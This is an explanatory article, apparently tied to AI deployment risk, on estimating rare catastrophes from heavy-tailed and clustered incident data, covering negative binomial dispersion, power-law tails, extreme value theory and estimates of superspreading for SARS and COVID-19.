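# Estimating the risk of rare catastrophes from heavy-tailed and clustered incident data, with application to AI deployments

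## Heavy tails, clustering and rare events: the basic ideas

Catastrophe risk estimation is the branch of applied statistics that deals with events so large and rare that the historical record contains few or none. Insurers use it to price disaster insurance, banks to decide how much capital to hold, climate scientists to judge extreme weather, and epidemiologists to study outbreaks in which one person infects dozens of others. AI systems in wide use pose the same problem because most incidents are small, a few might be very large, and the record is short.

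Much of the subject starts from one sum. If N incidents happen in a year, and their sizes (in deaths, dollars or some other unit of harm) are X₁, X₂ and so on, the year's total harm is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

A forecast of S needs the rate of incidents, the distribution of their sizes, especially for the largest incidents, and some account of how much incidents depend on one another. Actuaries usually estimate the rate and the sizes separately and assume the two are independent. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2009) describes how banks did this for losses from fraud, error and failed systems. Basel II, the international banking rules of the time, required a bank with its own model to estimate the annual loss it would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. The bank's own loss record had to cover at least five years (three for a bank just starting),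 and for many kinds of loss it included few or no large events. Banks filled the gap with other firms' losses and expert opinion, neither of which provides anything close to a thousand years of data.

### Counting incidents

The simplest model of N supposes that incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate λ. The count over a fixed period then has a Poisson distribution:

P(N = n) = λ^n e^(−λ) / n!

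The mean and variance of a Poisson distribution are both λ. This equality is a strong assumption, and it often fails. Didelot, Helekal and Roberts (2025), in *Ancestral process for infectious disease outbreaks with superspreading*, explain why it fails for disease. If every infected person stayed infectious for the same time and transmitted at the same rate, the number of people each one infects would follow a Poisson distribution. But some people stay infectious longer, meet more people, or have symptoms too mild to keep them at home, so the variance is larger than the mean. Statisticians call counts overdispersed when their variance is larger than that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

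The usual repair is to give each unit (a person, a firm, a hospital) its own rate. The rates vary between units according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the positive numbers, and each unit's count is Poisson given its rate. The result is the negative binomial distribution. If the rates have mean m and the gamma distribution has shape k, the variance of the rates is m²/k. The Poisson scatter around each rate adds m on average, so

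variance of N = m + m²/k

The dispersion parameter k measures how unequal the units are. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, write out the full probabilities, here with m for the mean:

P(N = n) = [Γ(n + k) / (n! Γ(k))] × (m/(m + k))^n × (k/(m + k))^k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. As k grows without limit the units become alike and the Poisson distribution returns. A k near zero means that most units have no incidents at all and a few have very many. Take m = 3 and k = 0.1. The variance is 93 instead of 3, and 71% of units have a count of zero, against 5% under a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Epidemiologists, who estimate k from outbreak data, apply the formula to the offspring distribution, the distribution of the number of further cases that one case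 directly causes. Its mean is the reproduction number R.

A good negative binomial fit does not show why the counts cluster, because the same distribution can arise from fixed differences between units or from a process in which each incident raises the chance of the next. The distinction matters for a forecast because the remedy differs. If a few bad units cause the clustering, the remedy is to find them, whereas contagion requires preventing one incident from leading to another.

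### The sizes of incidents

For sizes the useful object is the survival function, P(X > x), the probability that an incident is larger than x. Under an exponential distribution with mean m it is e^(−x/m), which falls very fast. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose survival function falls more slowly than any exponential. The lognormal distribution (that of a quantity whose logarithm follows the bell curve) is heavy-tailed in this sense. The case that matters most here is heavier still: the power-law tail,

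P(X > x) ≈ C x^(−β) for large x

with C a constant and β the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^β, and it does so however large x already is. There is no size at which the tail starts to fall off faster. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts two everyday quantities. The tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. Heights have a typical scale and city sizes, which follow a power law closely, do not. (Newman's exponent describes the probability density rather than the survival function, and so equals β + 1.)

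The exponent β determines which averages are finite. The r-th moment of X, the mean of X^r, equals r times the area under the curve x^(r−1) P(X > x). With a power-law tail, that curve behaves like x^(r−1−β) for large x, so the area is finite only if r is less than β. This gives three ranges of β.

- For β of 1 or less, even the mean is infinite. Any sample still has a finite average, but the average keeps climbing as the sample grows, because each new record event is large enough to drag it upward.
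- For β above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. The sample average does settle, but slowly. At β = 1.5 its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so that halving the error takes eight times the data rather than the usual four.
- For β above 2, mean and variance are both finite and the ordinary formulas for standard errors apply, though higher moments may still be missing.

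*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) cites evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite mean but infinite variance, and that losses pooled across banks may not even have a finite mean. Insurers have had to take this last possibility seriously.

The exponent also determines how much of the total harm comes from the largest events. In a pure power law with β above 1, the largest fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1−1/β) of all harm. The top 1% of events account for about 22% of the total when β = 1.5 and about 66% when β = 1.1, compared with less than 6% under an exponential distribution. An analyst who leaves out the top 1% because none of those events has happened yet therefore misses little of the total harm if the distribution is exponential, but most of it if β is near 1.

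### Overdispersed is not the same as heavy-tailed

A negative binomial is a poor model of catastrophe, even when a small k makes the counts highly variable, because its tail decays exponentially. Valiquette, Toulemonde and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions*, worked out how the tail of a count depends on the distribution of the underlying rates. When the rates have a gamma distribution, which makes the counts negative binomial, the ratio P(N > n + 1) / P(N > n) tends to m/(m + k) for large n. This limit is below 1 for every positive k, so a small k slows the decay but leaves it exponential. With m = 3 and k = 0.1, far out in the tail, the probability halves about every 21 units; with k = 0.01, it halves about every 208. If the rates have a power-law tail, the counts have one too, with the same exponent. Both kinds of count are overdispersed,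 so a large sample variance is not enough to distinguish them, but only counts with power-law rates are heavy-tailed in the sense that matters here.

Suppose the number of people harmed by an incident, X, has a mean of 3. The power law P(X > x) = x^(−β) for x ≥ 1, with β = 1.5 and X treated as continuous, has this mean because β/(β − 1) = 3. The chance that a given incident harms more than 300 people, 100 times the mean, is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, under the exponential distribution and 300^(−1.5), or about 1 in 5,200, under the power law. The table also includes the negative binomial with k = 0.1.

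| Chance that an incident harms more than | Exponential | Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | Power law, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people (the mean) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 30 people | 0.000045 | 0.024 | 0.0061 |
| 300 people | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00019 |
| 600 people | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000068 |

An incident at least ten times the mean is about four times as likely under the negative binomial as under the power law, but one at least a hundred times the mean is some 300 times as likely under the power law. Someone who compared the two hazards using a few hundred incidents, nearly all of moderate size, could easily rank them the wrong way round. The power-law estimate is also sensitive to β. With β = 2.5 and the same mean, the chance of an incident at least 100 times the mean drops from 1 in 5,200 to about 1 in 360,000.

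The same contrast carries over to the total S. When sizes are heavy-tailed (strictly, when they belong to the subexponential class, which includes all the heavy-tailed distributions in common use) and the incidents are independent, Shevchenko gives the approximation

P(S > z) ≈ E[N] × P(X > z) for large z

where E[N] is the mean number of incidents. It holds for Poisson and for negative binomial counts. Only the mean of N appears in it, so clustering in the counts hardly affects the chance of the very worst year, while the tail of X decides it. A disastrous year is most probably a year with one disastrous event. All of this rests on independence, though, and a common cause that makes many incidents large at once would break it.

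### The two limit theorems

Estimating β from a record that contains no catastrophes requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample and the values above a high threshold, limits how much one has to assume. It is based on two theorems.

One theorem concerns maxima. Divide the record into blocks of equal length, such as years, and keep the largest value in each. Fisher and Tippett, and later Gnedenko, showed that if the maximum of n independent values, suitably shifted and rescaled, has any limiting distribution as n grows, then this must be a generalized extreme value distribution:

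G(x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)], or exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ = 0

The shape parameter ξ distinguishes three types of limiting distribution for maxima. As Wong and Collins (2020) summarize in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, maxima tend to the Gumbel type (ξ = 0) when the underlying tail decays exponentially, the Fréchet type (ξ > 0) when it is fat, and the Weibull type (ξ < 0) when it is thin and ends at a finite value.

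For example, the maximum of n exponential values with mean 1 is at most ln n + x with probability (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel type. The maximum of n values with P(X > x) = x^(−β) is at most x n^(1/β) with probability (1 − x^(−β)/n)^n, which tends to exp(−x^(−β)), the Fréchet type. The largest exponential value therefore grows like ln n, and the largest power-law value grows like n^(1/β). With ten times as many events, the largest exponential value increases by about 2.3 times the mean event size, while the largest power-law value, at β = 1.5, becomes 4.6 times as large.

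The other theorem, due to Pickands and to Balkema and de Haan in the 1970s, concerns everything above a high threshold u. Let y be the amount by which an incident exceeds u. For nearly all the distributions in common use, as u rises, the distribution of y approaches the generalized Pareto distribution, with scale σ and the same shape ξ:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential. The formula is exact for a pure power law, where the chance of exceeding u + y, given that u has been exceeded, is ((u + y)/u)^(−β). This is the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = 1/β and σ = u/β. A heavier tail therefore means a larger ξ, and moments of order 1/ξ and above do not exist. If ξ is below 0, the excess cannot be larger than σ/|ξ|. Shevchenko notes that the studies of bank losses had found no such case, but that a control capping losses might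 create one.

Multiplying by the observed fraction of incidents above u turns the theorem into a forecast:

P(X > x) ≈ P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The analyst estimates P(X > u), σ and ξ from past events and applies the formula to an x larger than any of them. The result is sensitive to ξ, which is hard to estimate precisely. If u = 10 and σ = 6.7, the chance that an event above 10 also exceeds 300 is about 1 in 1,450 with ξ = 0.4 and about 1 in 88 with ξ = 0.8. Fifty events above the threshold are not enough to choose between these values, since the standard error at ξ = 0.6 is (1 + ξ)/√50, or about 0.23. *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* (Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve, 2023) suggests that trustworthy inference about extremes may require a sample of at least several thousand. Few of the hazards that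 people worry about most have that many recorded incidents.

Some count distributions do not belong to any of the three types. Valiquette and colleagues explain that a discrete distribution can belong to one only if P(N > n + 1) / P(N > n) tends to 1 as n grows. The negative binomial does not meet this condition, and the distribution of its maximum stays between two Gumbel curves without converging to either. For a Poisson distribution the ratio tends to 0, and the maximum of a very large sample is almost certain to be one of two neighbouring whole numbers.

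### What the theorems require

The theorems assume that the values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and that the threshold is high enough (or the blocks long enough) for the limit to be a reasonable approximation. Each of these conditions is hard to meet with incident data.

Dependence is the best understood of them. Hot days come in runs, and so do market crashes. If events far apart in time are nearly independent, the limit theorem for maxima survives with one correction, a number θ between 0 and 1 called the extremal index:

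P(largest of n values is at most x) ≈ P(X ≤ x)^(nθ)

*Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) gives the usual interpretation of θ as one divided by the average number of extreme values in a cluster. With θ = 1/3, extremes arrive in groups of three on average, and 900 observations are equivalent to about 300 independent ones for judging the maximum. Clustering therefore reduces the effective amount of information and widens the uncertainty of estimates, as *Asymptotic theory for the likelihood-based block maxima method in time series* (2025) notes. Analysts who work with a threshold often decluster first, keeping only the peak of each cluster. Block maxima need this less, because the largest values of two successive years usually fall far apart, as *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (2018) points out, but they discard every other large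 value in the block. Neither method helps against a shared cause that can occur at any time and affects every unit together, because then no stretch of the record is independent of the rest.

It is easy to accidentally violate the requirement that all the data come from one unchanging distribution. People may pool data from different sources when records are short, and Daouia and colleagues found that mixing data on two coronaviruses had made the tail for COVID-19 look heavier than it was. Pooling can also make a tail look too light. Shevchenko warns that shared databases of bank losses have a survival bias because they typically lack data from firms that collapsed, which had some of the largest losses. The hazard itself may also change. A new safeguard or a new kind of user gives next year's incidents a different distribution from last year's, and the limit theorems do not correct for that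 change.

A low threshold lets ordinary events distort the fit, while a high one leaves too few events to fit. The approach to the limit can also be extremely slow. Shevchenko notes that, for this reason, estimates from extreme value theory may be inaccurate for the g-and-h distribution, which is popular for modelling bank losses. Statisticians are still studying how to choose the threshold, as in Belzile and Davison's *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), and how to choose the block length when fitting maxima, as in *How long should a block be?* (2026).

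### Return levels and exposure

Engineers and climate scientists usually express the result of such a fit as a return level, the size that incidents exceed on average once in a stated period. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) defines z as the return level for a period of 1/p years if the largest event of a year exceeds z with probability p. The largest event in any one year therefore has a 1% chance of exceeding the hundred-year level. If the years are independent, the chance of exceeding that level at least once in a century is 63%, and exceeding it twice in a decade is possible, though the name misleads people into expecting such events at regular intervals.

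If incidents happen λ times a year, the level x for a period of T years approximately solves λ × P(X > x) = 1/T when T is long. With 1,000 incidents a year and a mean size of 3, as in the table, the ten-year level is 28 and the hundred-year level is 35 under the exponential distribution. Under the power law with β = 1.5, they are 464 and 2,154. A single event of size 2,154 would do about 70% as much harm as all the incidents of an average year combined.

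Years are a convenient unit for floods but a bad one for a technology whose use is growing, because λ then depends on how much people use it. If use grows tenfold and the risk per unit of use stays the same, the hundred-year event becomes a ten-year event. The remedy is to count incidents against exposure, the amount of use in which they could have happened, such as miles for cars, queries for a language model, or agent-hours for AI programs that act on their own. Without a record of exposure, a count of incidents cannot give a rate per unit of use. The incidents and the exposure also have to cover the same activity. Basel II required banks to capture losses from all material activities and exposures, and Shevchenko observes that losses from other banks are hard to use directly, partly because the volumes of business behind them differ.

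## Superspreading in SARS and COVID-19

Contact-tracing records are among the few that show how one incident led to the next. Health workers ask each patient whom they met, test those people, and try to establish who infected whom. The numbers of people each patient directly infected are a sample from the offspring distribution.

Epidemiologists long described a disease mainly by the average of these counts, R. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005), Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues looked at the whole distribution. They collected counts for several diseases, including SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2003, and fitted Poisson, geometric and negative binomial distributions to them. The geometric distribution is the negative binomial with k fixed at 1, and it allows for patients who stay infectious for different lengths of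 time. *A Bayesian Modelling Framework with Model Comparison for Epidemics with Super-Spreading* (Craddock, Spencer and Didelot, 2025) notes that the negative binomial with k left free fitted best.

For SARS in Singapore, the estimates were R = 1.63 and k = 0.16. *Comparisons of statistical distributions for cluster sizes in a developing pandemic* (Faddy and Pettitt, 2022) gives a 90% confidence interval for k of 0.11 to 0.64, which is wide but stays below 1. Together, R and k determine the distribution of the number of people each patient infects. The chance that a patient infects nobody is (k/(R + k))^k = (0.16/1.79)^0.16, or 68%, compared with e^(−1.63), or 20%, under a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Each patient's own expected number of infections follows a gamma distribution, and is below 1 for 73% of patients and above 8 for 6% of them. The most infectious fifth of patients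 cause about 88% of all infections.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues call a patient a superspreader if they infect more people than the 99th percentile of a Poisson distribution with mean R. For SARS in Singapore, that means six or more people. Under the Poisson distribution, 0.7% of patients would infect that many, compared with 9% under the fitted negative binomial. Superspreaders are most common when k is small but not extremely small. At k = 0.01 and the same R, 95% of patients infect nobody, so at most 5% can be superspreaders, though each would infect far more people.

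### Why most chains die out

Suppose one infected person arrives in a city, and let q be the probability that the chain of infections they start eventually dies out. If that person infects n people, each of the n starts a chain of their own, and all n chains have to die out. If the chains are independent, this happens with probability qⁿ. Averaging over n gives an equation for q, and for a negative binomial offspring distribution the sum has a simple form:

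q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The probability that a chain dies out, q, is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. When R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 1 and every chain ends. When R is above 1, there is a smaller solution that depends strongly on k. With R = 1.63 and k = 0.16, q is 0.88. Under a Poisson distribution with the same R, it is 0.34. The probability that the chains from ten separate arrivals all die out is 0.88¹⁰, or 28%, with k = 0.16, and about 1 in 45,000 under the Poisson distribution.

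Most chains that die out do so immediately, since 68% of first cases infect nobody. The chains that survive have to be large, because the mean number of cases in generation n is Rⁿ regardless of k. If only 12% of chains are still alive after many generations, those chains contain all the cases in generation n, an average of Rⁿ/0.12 each. Under the Poisson distribution, 66% are alive and the average is Rⁿ/0.66. A surviving SARS chain is therefore about five and a half times as large, on average, as a surviving chain of an equally contagious disease without superspreading. Several imported cases without an outbreak are weak evidence that a city is safe, since this is what usually happens even when R is well above 1.

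The equation assumes that the number of people someone infects does not depend on who infected them. Taube, Miller and Drake (2022), in *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, found some evidence against this. In 12 of the 18 reconstructed outbreaks with more than one superspreader, superspreaders infected other superspreaders more often than expected by chance. This may be because people who take risks meet others who do the same. Such correlation makes large outbreaks more likely than the equation implies.

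### Estimating k from traced cases

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the numbers of people whom n patients infected, with average x̄. The maximum likelihood method chooses the R and k under which these counts would have been most probable. For R the answer is simply x̄. For k there is no formula, and a computer searches for the value that maximizes the log-likelihood

ℓ(k) = Σ [ln Γ(xᵢ + k) − ln Γ(k) − ln xᵢ!] + n k ln(k/(k + x̄)) + n x̄ ln(x̄/(k + x̄))

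Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, recommends searching over 1/k rather than k. As the counts become more alike, k grows without limit, while 1/k approaches zero smoothly. Estimates of 1/k are also distributed more symmetrically around the true value. The analyst computes a confidence interval for 1/k and inverts its endpoints to get an interval for k. If the interval for 1/k reaches zero, the interval for k has no upper limit, and the data are compatible with a Poisson distribution.

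There is also a shortcut. Since the variance is R + R²/k, one can solve for k using the sample variance s²:

k ≈ x̄² / (s² − x̄)

The shortcut is easy to check by hand but depends heavily on the few largest counts.

Lloyd-Smith tested the maximum likelihood method on 10,000 simulated datasets for each combination of three means (0.5, 1 and 3), six values of k from 0.1 to 10, and four sample sizes from 10 to 300. The estimates of k were generally too high, which makes a disease look less clustered than it is. Small samples tend to miss the right-hand tail. With the SARS values, a sample of ten patients has a 38% chance of containing no superspreader, and without one the patients look fairly alike. In the simulations, ten patients gave unreliable estimates, thirty gave a roughly correct median with a long tail of overestimates, and a hundred were enough for good accuracy when k was 1 or less.

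The confidence intervals were also biased upward. A 90% interval should lie entirely above the true value 5% of the time and entirely below it 5% of the time. In nearly all of his settings, more than 5% of the intervals lay above the true k, and in none did more than 5% lie below it. A report that k is "significantly" above some value therefore deserves more suspicion than a report that k is significantly below one.

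Real outbreak records have gaps as well, and Lloyd-Smith simulated three ways in which they arise.

- **Tracers miss each infection with the same probability p.** The counts still follow a negative binomial, with mean (1 − p)R and the same k. R comes out too low, and k only becomes a little less precise.
- **Tracers miss patients who infected nobody.** These patients start no cluster, so the authorities are less likely to notice them. The estimate of k then comes out too high, and a larger sample does not help because the interval narrows around the wrong value. If tracers overlooked half of the SARS patients who infected nobody, the shortcut formula would give k = 0.26 instead of 0.16, and R = 2.5 instead of 1.63.
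- **Researchers study only outbreaks that grew large.** Such outbreaks usually had an early superspreader, so one might expect k to come out too low. It did not. The extra superspreaders roughly offset the usual small-sample bias. R suffered badly, though. When its true value was 0.5, the median estimate was above 1, because in any outbreak that reaches n cases those cases have caused at least n − 1 infections between them.

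Unlike these faults, pooling groups that differ from each other makes k too low, as Lloyd-Smith mentions. The pooled estimate is nearly always below the average of the groups' own values.

### When nobody knows who infected whom

Often the record contains only the sizes of clusters. These still carry information about k. In a cluster that one person started and that ended after j cases, everyone except the first person caught the disease from someone else in the cluster, so the j offspring counts must add up to j − 1. The sum of j independent negative binomial counts is again negative binomial, with mean jR and dispersion parameter jk. The probability of a final size j is

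P(size = j) = (1/j) × P(j offspring counts add up to j − 1)

= Γ(jk + j − 1) / (j! Γ(jk)) × (R/(R + k))^(j−1) × (k/(R + k))^(jk)

The factor 1/j removes the arrangements in which the chain would have ended before the jth case. With the SARS values, 68% of imported cases infect no one and 7% lead to a cluster of exactly two cases. Multiplying the probabilities of the sizes of all recorded clusters gives a likelihood for R and k.

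A cluster that is still growing is right-censored, meaning that its final size is not yet known. It should contribute P(size ≥ j) to the likelihood, the probability that a cluster reaches at least its current size j. Entering the current size as final would treat a large outbreak as a small one, and dropping growing clusters would remove the ones that contain most of the cases.

In *Dining-Out Behavior as a Proxy for the Superspreading Potential of SARS-CoV-2 Infections*, Chong, Li and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Hong Kong between February 2020 and April 2021. They had 6,391 clusters, of which 4,527 were single cases and the largest had 394 cases. They treated a cluster as still growing if it had gained a confirmed case in the 11 days before the date of the estimate, and re-estimated k in a moving window of 30 days, about four generations of infection. In the summer of 2020,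 when the city banned evening dining and limited restaurant tables to two people, R fell from 2.88 to 0.59. They report k on a logarithmic scale, and if the logarithms are natural, k rose from about 0.05 to 0.5. Because k depends on where people meet and can change within weeks, an estimate from one period may not apply to the next.

Cluster sizes can give a fairly precise estimate of k while leaving R very uncertain. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) gives an early estimate based only on the numbers of imported and local cases that countries had reported to the World Health Organization. With R set at 2.5, k was about 0.1 (95% credible interval 0.05 to 0.2), which means that about 10% of cases caused 80% of infections. When both parameters were estimated together, the interval for k hardly changed, but the interval for R ran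 from 1.4 to 12. The formula for zero infections shows why. At k = 0.1, raising R from 2.5 to 12 only lowers the share of cases that infect nobody from 72% to 62%, so the number of introductions that cause no further infections is weak evidence about R.

Superspreading can also be estimated without data on clusters. Pozderac and Skinner (2021), in *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA*, compared how fast early case numbers grew in different parts of the United States. If a few people cause most infections, early growth is erratic and differs widely between places. They found that the standard deviation of infectiousness was at least 3.2 times its mean. For a gamma distribution, the square of that ratio is 1/k, so k is about 0.1 or less, in line with the estimate from outbreak sizes. The agreement is reassuring, but their measure is infections per day, and growth rates can also differ because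 of local behaviour or testing.

### How much the missing cases matter

Estimates of k can depend more on which patients and infections the analyst counts than on the disease. *The role of super-spreading events in Mycobacterium tuberculosis transmission* (Melsew, Gambhir and colleagues, 2019) used unusually complete data on 4,190 tuberculosis patients and 18,030 of their contacts in Victoria, Australia, over 11 years. The number of infected contacts per patient had mean 0.77 and variance 5.06, and the maximum likelihood estimate of k was 0.16 (the shortcut gives 0.14). The fit looks good, since the negative binomial implies that 75% of patients infect nobody and the observed share was 76%.

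But the 4,190 patients include 1,878 whose tuberculosis was outside the lungs, and Melsew and colleagues assumed that none of these had infected anyone. Excluding them raises k to 0.36. Counting only close contacts gives 0.98, which makes the distribution nearly geometric. Counting only contacts who later fell ill, instead of everyone with a positive skin test, gives 0.036. The largest of these four estimates for the same epidemic is 27 times the smallest.

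The transmission-tree database of Taube and colleagues shows a related problem across many diseases. A transmission tree is a diagram linking each case to the person who infected them. The database has 382 published trees for 16 diseases, and half of the trees have three cases or fewer. Taube and colleagues estimated k from the 39 trees with at least 20 cases and two generations of spread. Each tree has many terminal cases, people who appear to have infected nobody. Some of these people did infect others, but the investigators stopped following them up or published the tree before anyone knew.

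Taube and colleagues therefore calculated k under two extreme assumptions. If all terminal cases are true zeros, the median k is 0.06 for SARS, 0.14 for COVID-19 and 0.24 for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease. If all terminal cases are left out, the estimates rise about tenfold. SARS then has the lowest median, 0.87, and MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer count as overdispersed. Published estimates from other data mostly fall between the two extremes, where we would expect the true values to be.

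Part of the tenfold rise is an artefact. Without terminal cases the data contain no zeros, but the fitted negative binomial still allows them, so it can match the data only with a lower estimate of how much patients vary in the number of people they infect. A zero-truncated negative binomial avoids this because it describes only the patients who infected someone, but the analyst must then infer the number of zeros from the shape of the rest of the distribution instead of observing it.

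False zeros lower the estimate of k, whereas missing zeros raise it. A false zero occurs when a patient whose contacts nobody traced is recorded as having infected no one. This is a serious problem for any record that doesn't distinguish "no further incident" from "nobody checked."

### The range of k for COVID-19

*Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic* (Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall, 2023) reviewed 28 studies. Their estimates of k ranged from 0.04, in the Indian state of Karnataka, to 2.97, in Israel, with a median of 0.31. In 26 of the 28 studies, k was below 1. The review pooled the 32 estimates that had a sample size and a usable confidence interval, which gave a k of 0.41, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.60. If R is 2.5, 57% of cases infect nobody when k is 0.23, and 37% infect nobody when k is 0.60.

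The pooled value should not be taken as a measurement of a single quantity, because sampling error explains almost none of the variation between estimates (I², the usual statistic for disagreement between studies, was 100%). Much of the variation comes from the choices described above. In Karnataka, k was 0.04 for all 6,824 cases, 0.12 for the 956 cases whose contacts health workers had confirmed tracing, and 0.22 for the three largest clusters. For Hong Kong, the review lists values from 0.32 to 2.30. The highest comes from only 89 cases and has an interval from 0.39 to infinity, as one would expect from a small sample given Lloyd-Smith's simulations.

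Some of the variation in k reflects real differences between settings. In Hunan, China, k was 0.72 for infections within households, 0.64 within extended families, 0.19 among social contacts and 0.14 in the wider community. Households are small and their members all spend time together, so the number of people each case infects there cannot vary much.

### Is the tail heavier than a negative binomial?

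Every estimate of k so far assumes a negative binomial distribution, which has an exponential tail. Wong and Collins doubted that real superspreading has such a tail. They searched the scientific literature for events in which one person had infected more than six others, six being the top of the usual range of R for SARS and COVID-19. They excluded clusters in which some infections might have come from a later generation. This left 45 COVID-19 events and 15 SARS events, with a mean of 19.7 infections. The largest event, in a Hong Kong apartment, had 187.

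They examined the tail with three tools.

A Zipf plot shows the share of events larger than x against x, with both axes logarithmic. A power law gives a straight line with slope −β, and an exponential tail gives a downward curve that steepens as x grows.

A mean-excess plot shows, for each threshold u, the average amount by which events above u exceed it. An exponential distribution gives a flat line, because the average excess is the same for every u. A generalized Pareto distribution with ξ between 0 and 1 gives a rising straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). For a pure power law the mean excess is u/(β − 1), so at β = 1.5, events above 10 exceed 10 by an average of 20, and events above 50 exceed 50 by an average of 100.

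The Hill estimator turns the same idea into a number. Sort the events from largest to smallest as X₍₁₎, X₍₂₎ and so on, choose how many of the largest to use, j, and calculate

ξ̂ = (1/j) × Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ⱼ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1 to j

For a power law, this averages to 1/β. To make a Hill plot, the analyst repeats the calculation for every j and looks for a range of j where the estimate is stable.

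Wong and Collins concluded from all three that the tail was consistent with a power law with β between 1 and 2, which would imply a finite mean and an infinite variance. They also treated each event as the largest in its own transmission cluster and fitted the three limiting distributions for maxima (Fréchet, Gumbel and Weibull). Only the Fréchet, which is the limit for power-law tails, passed their goodness-of-fit tests at the 5% level. They suggest a mechanism based on the gamma mixing that turns a Poisson distribution into a negative binomial. If a quantity is exponential for each person, and the rate varies between people according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the survival function over the whole population is (1 + x/b)^(−a). This is a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/a, which has a power-law tail.

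To show what drives the conclusion, the table compares a negative binomial with a power law, both restricted to events with more than six infections. The negative binomial has R = 3 and k = 0.1, the values Wong and Collins used for their own comparison. The power law has β = 1.5 and starts just above six infections.

| | Negative binomial, R = 3, k = 0.1 | Power law, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean infections per event | 22.2 | 19.5 |
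| Chance that the largest of 60 events reaches 187 | 2% | 32% |
| Share of infections beyond the 50th in an event | 8% | 24% |
| Share of infections beyond the 200th in an event | 0.03% | 12% |

Both distributions have roughly the recorded mean, but an event as large as the Hong Kong one would be surprising under the negative binomial. Lowering k to 0.05 raises the chance of such an event to 36%, but the mean event would then have 32 infections, well above the recorded 19.7. This is evidence for a heavier tail, though it rests largely on one event.

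The Hill estimates are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula gives a positive number for any distribution. Applied to the negative binomial in the table, it gives a value close to 1 for all events above six and about 0.34 for only those above 50. Only this decline with rising threshold reveals the exponential tail, and of 60 events only three to five would be above 50. Wong and Collins tested their estimate by multiplying each count by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and separately by deleting up to ten events, 10,000 times each. The estimate of ξ stayed above 0.5 throughout. Reporting errors of this size therefore do not affect the estimate much, but a negative binomial could pass the same check at a low threshold.

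Their simulations of rival explanations are more relevant. They generated 10,000 sets of maxima from negative binomials with R between 0 and 6 and k between 0 and 1, and merged or replaced up to 40% of the entries to imitate bad reporting. These simulations could not reproduce the recorded events. But if they drew k uniformly from that range, only about a tenth of the simulations had k below 0.1, where the negative binomial comes closest to a heavy tail.

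Selection bias is a bigger problem. Scientists write up outbreaks because they are remarkable, so large ones are overrepresented in the literature. If the chance of a write-up is proportional to the number of infections, a power law with a true exponent of 2.5 appears in the literature with an exponent of 1.5, and a hazard with finite variance looks like one with infinite variance. This kind of selection can make the exponent badly wrong, but it cannot turn an exponential tail into a power law, because multiplying e^(−cx) by x leaves the decay exponential.

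Wong and Collins partly answered this with a South Korean contact-tracing dataset that was not selected for size, covering 5,165 cases and the 1,347 infections they caused. They found ξ between about 0.3 and 0.8, both for these data and for their main sample with 14 more events added from news reports. They regard this as similar to their main result, but ξ = 0.3 corresponds to β = 3.3, where the variance is finite. The extra data therefore support a heavy tail more strongly than they support an infinite variance.

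Sixty events would be too few to estimate the exponent β precisely, even if they were a fair sample. If a generalized Pareto fit gave ξ = 0.6, the standard error would be 0.21, so the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.0, and β could be anything from 1 to 5. The Hill estimator has a smaller standard error, ξ/√j, but only because it assumes a pure power-law tail. Reaching 60 events also required pooling two viruses, and, as noted earlier, Daouia and colleagues found that the mixture made the tail for COVID-19 look heavier.

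Finally, nobody can infect more people than they meet, so a power law for infections must end somewhere near the size of the largest gatherings. A distribution with an upper limit has a finite variance, but that variance depends on where the limit is. With β = 1.5, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 people roughly triples the mean squared size of an event, whereas under the negative binomial in the table it would make no visible difference. "Infinite variance" is best understood to mean that a variance calculated from past outbreaks mostly reflects the largest one so far.

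### Other distributions

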